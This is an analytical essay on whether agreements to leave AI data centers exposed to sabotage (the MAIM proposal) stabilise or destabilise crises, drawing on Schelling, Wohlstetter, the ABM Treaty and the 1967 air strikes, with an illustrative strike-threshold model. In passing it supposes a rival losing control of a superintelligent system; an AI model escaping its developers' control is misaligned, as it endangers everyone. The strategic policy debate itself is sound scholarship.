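# Crisis Stability When AI Data Centers Are Left Open to Attack by Agreement

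## What crisis stability means and how exposed targets affect it

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. American strategists worked out the concept in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each acquiring the means to destroy the other. The central idea is that the danger of war depends less on how much damage the two sides can do than on whether either gains by attacking first. Rivals who could ruin each other may still be fairly safe if the victim of a surprise attack can always retaliate, but even much smaller arsenals may put rivals in great danger if whoever attacks first wins.

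Crisis stability matters for artificial intelligence because some strategists want rival powers to agree not to harden or hide the data centers where they build their most advanced systems. Each side could then stop the other's bid for dominance by open attack or sabotage. That threat is the basis of a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Such an agreement, which can be called agreed exposure, might restrain both sides, or it might offer each of them an easy first strike during a crisis. Cold War strategists faced a similar problem with cities and bombers, and they concluded that exposed cities discourage a first strike while exposed bombers invite one.

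### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how two rational adversaries who both prefer peace could still attack each other. The paper, which became chapter 9 of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may shoot first if he thinks the householder is about to shoot. The householder knows this, so he has a reason to fire before the burglar does, and the burglar can work that out too.

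The same loop occurs between states. If a surprise attack carries an advantage, each side is slightly tempted to strike, but not enough to act on that temptation alone. Each side sees that the other is tempted and grows more afraid, which gives it another reason to strike first. The other side notices this, and its own fear grows. After enough rounds, a war might start that neither government wanted when the crisis began.

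Schelling was not satisfied that calculating players would really go round this loop, so he built a small game to find out. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is worth more than victory, so two players who trust each other's reasoning will hold back. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even though it should not, through irrationality, a mistake, or because it secretly prefers war. Both players know these chances. For a player who expects the other side to mean to hold back too, the sums come out like this:

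| Chance that each side attacks anyway | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At 0.2 the risk makes both players worse off but doesn't change what they should do. At 0.8 each would rather attack and knows that the other would too, and both finish with zero. If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack and *P* is the chance that the other side attacks anyway, holding back is the better choice as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

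In this version of the game, each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the initial risks while they stay below the threshold. If the danger from just one side crosses the threshold, both attack, because the less dangerous side now has reason to strike and the other can see it. A small change in the underlying danger can therefore turn a quiet standoff directly into war.

The spiral returns when warning is imperfect. A radar crew can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept more false alarms. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its rival reason to make the same adjustment when it sees this. Each side's chance of starting a war then rises with the other's, even though neither has decided on war. Depending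 on the numbers, these chances may level off or keep rising. Both sides would be better off with warning systems less prone to false alarms, but Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to police, because that tendency depends largely on officers' orders for interpreting the evidence, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### Exposed cities, protected weapons

Exposed targets affect crisis stability by changing the value of surprise. If an attacker achieves surprise with probability *Q*, the condition for holding back becomes *P* less than 1 − *Qh*. When a first strike is less likely to work, or gains less if it does, a crisis can involve more accidents and suspicion before anyone has reason to attack.

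A country can therefore gain from being unable to surprise its enemy. Suppose, in the game above, that one side has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally and the other a 0.2 chance. The steadier side does better to strike, the less steady side knows this, and both get zero. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would prefer to wait, and both would be better off. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, so if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

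For nuclear powers, the safeguard is a force that can survive attack. In his account, the balance between them is stable only when a first strike by either would leave the other able to strike back. Measures against surprise attack should therefore protect weapons before they protect people, and the number of weapons is a poor guide to safety. Two hundred bombers that are safe on the ground may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

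Schelling extended the point to missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to punish the attacker, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. To leave the country with fewer than 100, the attacker has to fire a little over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. A higher cap on missile numbers might therefore be more stable than a lower one, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by disarmament. Schelling thought the example too simple to make a strong case for arms races. He also suggested that the US Navy, while searching urgently for ways to detect submarines, should hope that the problem had no solution, because a Soviet submarine crew that felt safe had no need to fire early.

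An exposed city, unlike an exposed weapon, gives an enemy no military reason to strike first, because destroying it would be a terrible punishment but would not stop the victim from launching its missiles. The city serves as a hostage, giving its owner a reason to behave. Rulers once handed over real hostages to back a promise. Long-range weapons, as Schelling observed, let each government hold the other's population at risk while the people stay at home. The resulting rule is that a crisis is more stable when cities are exposed and weapons are not. Because the rule depends on incentives, it offers much less comfort against leaders who do not mind losing cities or who have lost control of their own forces.

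The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of this logic into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. According to the Department of State (1972), the treaty banned any nationwide defense against ballistic missiles but let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 launchers in each. Most cities therefore stayed open to attack, while some of the missiles meant for retaliation could be defended. The two governments also promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede each other's checks on compliance. They reasoned in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) that limits on defenses would help to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. A country able to shield its cities might come to think that it could strike first and survive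 the retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, six months after giving notice, according to the Atomic Archive's summary, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

The treaty is the nearest precedent for agreed exposure, though it mainly left cities exposed. It did not require either side to expose its deterrent, and Schelling gives a reason not to require this. Once missiles can destroy anything the enemy can find, weapons are protected mainly by being hidden, and an inspection scheme that keeps them under constant watch also shows an attacker where to aim.

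### Bombers on the ground

In 1958 many people on both sides of the Atlantic believed that nuclear weapons had made general war nearly impossible, since any attacker would face ruin in return. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, another RAND paper, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that this confused having weapons with having weapons that would survive an attack. Deterrence requires the ability to strike second. A retaliatory force has to operate safely in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to undermine the threat of retaliation.

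American bomber bases close to the Soviet Union were weak at the second step. They had seemed attractive in the late 1940s because bombers then had short ranges, but they were also within easy reach of Soviet weapons. By Wohlstetter's estimate, the Soviets could deliver roughly 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with missiles more than twice as accurate, and the defenders would get far less warning. Because of this vulnerability, the US Air Force had already begun bringing many of the bombers home in the early 1950s. It kept the overseas bases mainly for refueling, especially for planes returning from a strike.

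Cost also favored the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other support, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favor. Spreading the bombers over more bases would help only temporarily, since each new base cost the defender far more than an extra missile cost the attacker.

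He also saw that missiles stationed near the enemy that could strike first but could not survive an attack would look like preparations for a first strike, and would tend to provoke the war they were meant to deter. If both sides had such forces, waiting would be the riskiest choice for each, as in a gun duel in a Western.

The clearest real example came nine years later and did not involve nuclear weapons. On the morning of June 5, 1967, during a crisis that many observers expected to end in war, Israel sent all but twelve of its nearly 200 operational jets against Egypt, according to *Operation Focus*, a University of Michigan teaching page. The first strikes hit 18 Egyptian airfields, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, a volume of military history, and Israel attacked Syrian and Jordanian airfields later that day.

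The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces*, a memorandum from June 1967, describes the attacks. The Israeli pilots came in through gaps in the radar coverage at about 150 feet, some of them after first flying out over the Mediterranean to arrive from the northwest. They generally disabled runways and radars first and then attacked the aircraft on the ground, making three or four passes at each field. At some bases three or more aircraft stood wingtip to wingtip in the open. The Arab air forces had made very little effort to disperse or camouflage their planes and apparently none to build more protective walls around them. Most of the 440 aircraft that Israel claimed to have destroyed never left the ground.

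Press reports at the time credited Israel's success to secret weapons. The CIA analysts thought ordinary cannon fire, skilled flying and excellent intelligence explained nearly all of it, so exposure was only part of the reason, and a worse air force might have wasted the chance. Still, exposure let Israel destroy far more aircraft than it lost. By the count in *Operation Focus*, Egypt lost 80 percent of its bombers and 55 percent of its fighters on the first day, while Israel lost 19 planes. The losing side had few aircraft left to strike back with and no time to rebuild an air force in a six-day war.

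Those parked aircraft could have done Israel great harm if they had flown first, but because they were left in the open, they could do none once Israel attacked. Weapons that are both dangerous and exposed make a crisis less stable because they give the enemy a reason to strike early and their owner a reason to use them before losing them.

### Striking first and striking sooner

The 1967 attack is also the textbook case of a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the other side is about to attack. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. *Striking First*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), explains that a state preempts because it would rather strike first than second, and attacks preventively because it would rather fight sooner than later.

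Governments use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely, and "preemptive" sounds better. International law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense and usually rejects a preventive one. Preemptive wars are very rare. Mueller and colleagues judge that the Six-Day War is arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Even there, whether an Arab attack was imminent is open to dispute, and a fifty-year retrospective in the journal New Politics reopened the question. Preventive wars are more common. In 1914 German leaders, who overestimated how fast Russia was growing, believed that a great European war was inevitable and that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, so fighting that year looked better than waiting.

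Preemptive and preventive attacks require different knowledge. Before a preemptive attack, a government can often see the enemy's forces and has to guess whether they are about to move. Before a preventive attack, it has to forecast what the rival will be able to do years later, and perhaps needs to believe only that the rival *might* use that ability. In both cases, according to Mueller and colleagues, leaders weigh the advantage of going first against their certainty that the threat is real. Political consequences also matter. In October 1973, Israel would have gained a considerable military advantage by attacking Egypt first, but it held back because it expected too much political damage.

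Some cases combine features of prevention and preemption. A threat may be years away but preventable only now, so the motive is preventive but the urgency is typical of preemption. A rival's AI project could easily produce this mixture. A government might want to destroy a data center because it fears what the system inside will be able to do next year, and feel that it has only days to act. If it also expects its own data centers to be attacked, Schelling's loop starts alongside the preventive motive, and each side has two reasons to move early.

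### What an exposed data center holds

Compute means the AI chips, and the data centers housing them, that developers use to train and run models. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The model's weights are the very large set of numbers that result, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Bombing a data center destroys compute and may interrupt a training run, but it does not affect copies of the weights already stored elsewhere.

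A data center resembles a city in some ways. It is expensive, it is useful in peacetime, and its owner would badly want to keep it. If it were destroyed, the owner could still retaliate with missiles and saboteurs. On this view, each side's data centers are hostages, and leaving them exposed should make both governments more careful.

But a data center may also be producing a weapon. If the model in training could disable the other side's forces, or help its owner permanently overtake every rival, a rival could remove the danger by destroying the data center before the model can be used. Knowing this, the owner has reason to speed up the work or to strike the rival's data centers first. The same data center might be a hostage in an ordinary year and much more threatening in the last weeks of a training run. The cases therefore have to show whether an exposed data center is more like a city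 or a bomber parked in the open.

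## The proposal to leave AI data centers open to attack

MAIM is a plan to deter any country from bidding for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) presents it alongside measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading and to keep the United States competitive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

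Hendrycks and colleagues start with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons that make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. They expect the government to disable the rival's project rather than wait, and the rival to see this coming and hold back. In its simplest form, the resulting standoff needs no treaty.

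The proposal is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but that the first country to automate its AI research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

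MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and critics have sometimes answered one when they meant to answer the other. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, which Delaney considers about 70 percent likely. China must then do enough sabotage to set American AI back by at least six months (60 percent). Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

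The recommendation is that governments should make such a standoff more likely and more stable, in part by agreeing to leave their data centers open to attack. A government could accept the whole forecast and still reject this recommendation, choosing instead to protect its data centers by building them under a mountain.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a rival's project as a ladder. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI.

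The lower rungs give the other side a chance to back down before anything explodes. They also let the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if talks have failed to settle what each side will tolerate, an early, limited attack can show what the attacker will not accept.

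Missile strikes are supposed to be a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that whether they remain one depends on how well AI companies protect themselves against other kinds of attack. Governments and companies will guard their most important projects more closely as the stakes rise, and they may have thousands of AI systems finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. If hackers and saboteurs can no longer get in, missile strikes would be the only deterrent left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A single frightened government without good enough hackers would be enough to create it. Cyberattacks may already be a weak deterrent, since even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, very few have done severe damage.

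Sabotage may also become less effective with repeated use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises the possibility that each side will repair whatever weakness the last attack exploited, until no methods are left. An agreement that only limited hardened construction and air defenses would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed. To keep missile strikes as a last resort, rivals would also have to remain vulnerable to some less escalatory forms of sabotage.

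### What the two sides would agree to

For now, large AI data centers are exposed to attack even without an agreement. They are huge, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that they give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Building underground would therefore set a country back by years, and even a delay of months may matter in the AI race.

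They call for "formal understandings" against fortifying AI facilities, modeled on the ABM Treaty, because data centers could still be built underground. They also want data centers built in remote places. Delaney explains that a strike far from cities, bases and other vital infrastructure would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war.

Other writers have suggested what the understandings might contain. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, raise the idea of an international ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. Security would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival governments watch the work and interfere with it. Delaney more specifically advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to aim for level 5 on a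 five-level security scale, the level that could withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. In mid-2025 *Against racing to AGI* placed AI companies at around level 2 or 3.

It is hard to see how anyone would build security that only governments can breach. Spies who can get close enough to corrupt a model can often copy its weights too. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is not worried by this and counts stealing weights as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. The country that paid for the model might disagree, and theft would give a second government whatever capabilities made the first one dangerous.

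The same commenter suggests that countries might agree to keep their compute concentrated in a few places even after technical progress had made this unnecessary. Some conditions might not need consent, because a government could threaten to attack any large underground data center that a rival began to build. Exposure that is nominally agreed could therefore rest partly on threats.

Proponents present the arrangement as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until countries can move to a steadier one that inspectors can verify. It may not last much longer than that anyway. As *Against racing to AGI* observes, better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will at some point let developers advance without giant data centers, and an agreement to leave them exposed will then restrain very little.

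### Hostage or target

The ABM Treaty looks like a good precedent until one asks what an attacker would get by destroying the thing left exposed.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides leave exposed | Cities | Data centers |
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| What an attacker gains by destroying it | Almost nothing of military use | The end, or at least the delay, of the capability it fears |

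A data center left open to attack serves as a hostage, as cities did, but it also contains what the attacker fears. A government that destroys the data center where a rival is training a dangerous model removes the threat, at least for a while, whereas destroying a city would not have disarmed the rival.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, makes a similar argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction). Peace held during the Cold War because neither side could launch a successful first strike, but Mazarr sees MAIM as institutionalizing such a strike.

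Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction but think that critics make too much of the difference. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation. Under MAIM, a government instead disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. In the stricter terms used earlier, it is mostly prevention.

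Their answer deals with the objection that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also removes a source of restraint. The threat of retaliation made a nuclear first strike unattractive. If MAIM can do without that threat, nothing in MAIM itself holds back a government that is tempted to strike too early or on poor evidence, so any restraint has to come from outside the scheme.

The threat of retaliation would provide some restraint. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that sabotaging a rival's AI project doesn't generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. This is the best argument for seeing data centers as hostages. Unlike Egypt after it lost its aircraft in June 1967, a country that loses a data center can still hit back. If two countries have AI industries of about the same value, each can expect to lose roughly as much as it destroys, so neither gains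 much by attacking first.

The argument weakens when one side is behind in AI. Suppose one country has ten large data centers, its rival has two, and an exchange of attacks destroys them all. The leader loses far more, and the weaker country no longer has to worry that the leader will become impossible to catch. The risk of losing its own two data centers gives the weaker country little reason not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in any other way. Exposure therefore restrains the governments with the strongest motive to strike much less than it restrains those with the most AI to lose.

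A country might come to run its cyber forces, or much of its military planning, on AI systems in the same data centers. An attack on them would then weaken its ability to respond, which would make the data centers more like the Egyptian airfields.

Leaving data centers open to attack is also meant to restrain the country that owns them, but this works only if restraint keeps the data centers safe. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that this would work. They argued that stopping an AI program leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, because it loses the program either way. A government in that position may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

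Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave a rival free to pursue safer ones. Even a rival that ignored the threat would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

The first part of this reply is right about a data center that also does a lot of other work. If a building runs hospitals' software and trains ordinary commercial models, its owner gives up only the recursion by complying but risks the whole building by refusing. The difference between those two losses gives the hostage its value. The best hostages would therefore be busy, general-purpose data centers that many people depend on.

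Some measures meant to support MAIM could also make a crisis less stable. Remote siting takes people out of danger, and more specialized AI infrastructure, which Wildeford and Delaney mention as another way to uphold the arrangement, would move ordinary business elsewhere. The site would then hold mostly the project that the rival fears. A strike on it would be less likely to start a world war, and for the same reason it would be easier to order. In Schelling's account, cities served as hostages because destroying one would be so terrible. Supporters of MAIM could fairly answer that a threat too terrible to carry out would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. But if the aim is to stop either side from attacking first in a crisis, making an attack more bearable works against it.

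### Problems for any threat against AI projects

Many of the standard objections to MAIM would apply equally if every data center were in a bunker. The fullest list comes from MIRI, which sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line, and the side making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. That side must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must care about harms and benefits.

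MIRI thinks MAIM is weakest on red lines. AI tends to improve across the board, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and there is no signal when a company hands a little more of that research to its models. A country could reach a recursion in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same criticism and contrast gradual AI progress with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for routine activity.

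Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would be clear enough, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no one has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. Laws also work with inexact words like "reasonable". This is a good answer when the danger is a deliberate leap, since a government planning one will know roughly what it is risking, but it is weaker when progress is gradual and both sides may believe they are still within bounds.

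They also disagree about speed. MIRI warns that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that better monitoring would allow earlier red lines with more room for error. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, both of which are easier to observe than what a model is learning. But such a rule would also delay many useful applications of AI, and adopting it would mean abandoning the idea that rivals can keep frontier data centers as long as they leave them unprotected.

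AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it is hard to see what a rival is doing, and MIRI argues that MAIM's way of dealing with this is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack gives governments leverage to demand inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when its threat applies. It could get around this by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival allowed inspections, which MIRI describes as blackmail that states have reason to resist. Agreed exposure does somewhat better because both sides promise at the start not to conceal their sites, so neither has to extort the locations from the other. However, knowing where a data center is doesn't reveal what is running inside it.

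MIRI expects sabotage mainly to delay AI projects, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something looks wrong. In tabletop exercises, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace, though MIRI admits that this is a small sample. The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a government that expects to gain lasting security or dominance. Such a government might be deterred only by threats to hit things other than AI. Relying on those threats would move MAIM from denial, which makes the project fail, toward punishment, which makes the country suffer for trying. MIRI considers credible threats of denial more stable than threats of punishment.

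Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful if it slows a rival down, even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence altogether. Neither side mentions that this objection partly favors agreed exposure, because the easier it is to stop a project at the data center, the less reason anyone has to threaten power grids and cities.

Mazarr doubts that countries could carry out the threat. He writes that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a much easier target, with billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few enormous buildings, lax security at most companies, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Mazarr seems to have a different goal in mind than they do. Interrupting one training run might require hitting only a few sites, while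 disabling a whole country's AI industry would require hitting far more.

If Mazarr is right, a first strike would not be easy, so exposed data centers would do little to destabilize a crisis or to restrain anyone from racing ahead. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, an attack would probably work, so exposure would discourage a country from racing ahead but also tempt its rivals to strike. It would be hard for an agreement to strengthen that restraint without also strengthening the temptation.

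Even a country able to attack a data center might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders thinking of sabotaging an American AI project would have to consider the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague deterrence works. Both points can be true, in which case a data center could be physically exposed but still well protected, because an attacker would risk nuclear retaliation.

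The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls threatening retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it destabilizing, since it undermines the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends. But it seems to help crisis stability, because it makes striking first riskier. Rivals drafting an agreement would have to decide how to treat threats of retaliation. If the agreement banned bunkers but did not address these threats, each side could regain the protection it had promised not to build by announcing that it would retaliate.

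Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage and other hostile uses of AI may be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think attribution matters, since fear of sabotage can deter a project even if no one can prove who did it. Such fear can deter the project's owner before an attack, but afterward, an owner whose training run has failed for no obvious reason might blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, and attack in return.

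### Does the danger come from the exposure?

The most serious charge in the RAND commentary was that MAIM would make crises worse. As Mazarr quotes it, each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments with or without MAIM, and that those governments would have the means of sabotage anyway. In their view, clear escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections would at least give some order to a conflict that would otherwise have none.

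This is a convincing reply to critics of the forecast. *Against racing to AGI* is much more critical of MAIM, but it accepts part of this argument, namely that an unrestrained AI race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. The paper does not claim to know which risk is greater.

The reply does not adequately defend agreed exposure. Fear of a rival's superintelligence motivates a strike, but exposure affects whether the strike would succeed. By Schelling's reasoning, two governments may be more likely to fight if their data centers are easy targets, even if they fear each other no more than before. Exposure will likewise lower the strike threshold, which is the probability of a dangerous breakthrough above which attacking looks better than waiting.

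Several RAND analysts recommend the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to invest in intelligence, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its own systems so that they are hard to knock out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise draws on the Cold War to recommend a more resilient AI industry. This approach is close to what Wohlstetter wanted for bombers. It removes the option of an easy first strike, but it would also protect a country that really was making a bid for dominance.

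Mazarr worries less about that last possibility because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so that no single moment would leave one side facing defeat. He concedes that a decisive threshold, if one appeared, could change this. His disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore partly about how AI will develop, as well as about strategy. A rival's bunker may look like the last stage before conquest if a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, but it is an expensive precaution if progress is gradual.

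Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country that hardens its AI facilities while refusing inspections and negotiation has confirmed its hostile intentions, and that others could justifiably consider more serious measures. This conclusion seems too quick. A country might bury its facilities because it fears an attack, which is how Schelling's loop begins, and MAIM gives it good reason to be afraid.

Supporters of the proposal could make a better case from construction times. Burying a data center takes so long that a rival would know years in advance that it was losing its chance to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the temptation to act before such an opportunity is lost. A worried government would want to attack before the site was protected, even if the machines inside were months or years from doing anything dangerous. An agreement not to bury data centers would remove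 that deadline. This is the strongest argument for agreed exposure in particular. It is weaker as an objection to Mazarr's milder measures, such as spare capacity, because a country can add that gradually and there is no single date on which it becomes safe.

A training run nearing completion also sets a deadline, and leaving the data center exposed does not postpone it. Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the time a country would need to go secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Rivals might dismantle some data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Each side would then have longer to notice a dash for dangerous AI and to talk before deciding whether to attack. But if models able to automate AI research already exist, even a small stock of chips might be enough for a quick dash. Countries might then have to delete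 those models as well, which Barnett and Scher expect to be hard to verify.

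## When a strike on exposed compute looks worthwhile

A government that fears a rival's AI project can do nothing and risk the rival gaining a decisive advantage. It can also attack, but then it bears the cost of the attack, may lose data centers of its own, and may still fail to stop the project. Simple algebra shows when attacking looks better.

Let *p* be the chance that the project will produce a dangerous breakthrough if nobody interferes, and *L* the government's loss if it does. The expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. An attack has a direct cost *c*, which includes diplomatic damage as well as weapons. With probability *q* the rival retaliates in kind, and the government loses compute worth *H*. The attack works with probability *s*, so some of the original danger remains even after the government has paid for it. Attacking is the better choice when

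c + qH + (1 − s)pL < pL

Solving for *p* gives the strike threshold:

p* = (c + qH)/(sL)

Political scientists consider much the same factors without the algebra. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) lists variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the list from a revised version of the study. The list covers the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Effectiveness corresponds to *s* and cost to *c* + *qH*. The other two mostly affect *L*, since a stronger rival is more frightening if leaders expect a fight anyway.

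### Exposed and hardened sites

The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and *c*, *H* and *L* matter only in relation to one another.

| | Meaning | Both sides exposed | Both sides hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Direct cost of attacking | 2 | 10 |
| q | Chance of retaliation in kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | Value of one's own compute lost to it | 20 | 7.5 |
| s | Chance that the attack works | 0.8 | 0.3 |
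| L | Loss if the rival succeeds | 100 | 100 |
| p* | Strike threshold | 0.15 | 0.46 |

*H* is lower for hardened sites because retaliation, like the first strike, is less likely to succeed against them. With compute worth 25, the government loses 20 on average if retaliation succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 7.5 if it succeeds 30 percent of the time.

If both sides' data centers were exposed, the government would attack once it put the chance of a breakthrough above 15 percent. It could therefore start a war over a danger that most likely did not exist. If both sides hardened their data centers, the threshold would triple to 45 percent.

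Open data centers do restrain their owners, as supporters of agreed exposure argue. If the rival could not retaliate, the threshold in the exposed case would fall from 0.15 to 0.025, so most of the government's caution comes from fear for its own compute. Hardening on both sides preserves this restraint. It reduces the harm from retaliation and the chance that the first attack works by the same proportion, so the threat of retaliation adds 0.125 to the threshold either way. The threshold is higher in the hardened case, at 0.46, entirely because the attacker's losses it would bear even without retaliation are larger relative to the chance of success.

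If only the rival hardens its sites, the government's threshold for attacking rises to 0.67. If only the government hardens, its threshold falls to 0.07, because it has an easy target and less to lose. Two countries that both hardened would be safer from each other than two that stayed exposed, but the one that finished first would have a much lower threshold for attacking until the other caught up. Avoiding that period may be a better reason for an agreement than any benefit of exposure itself.

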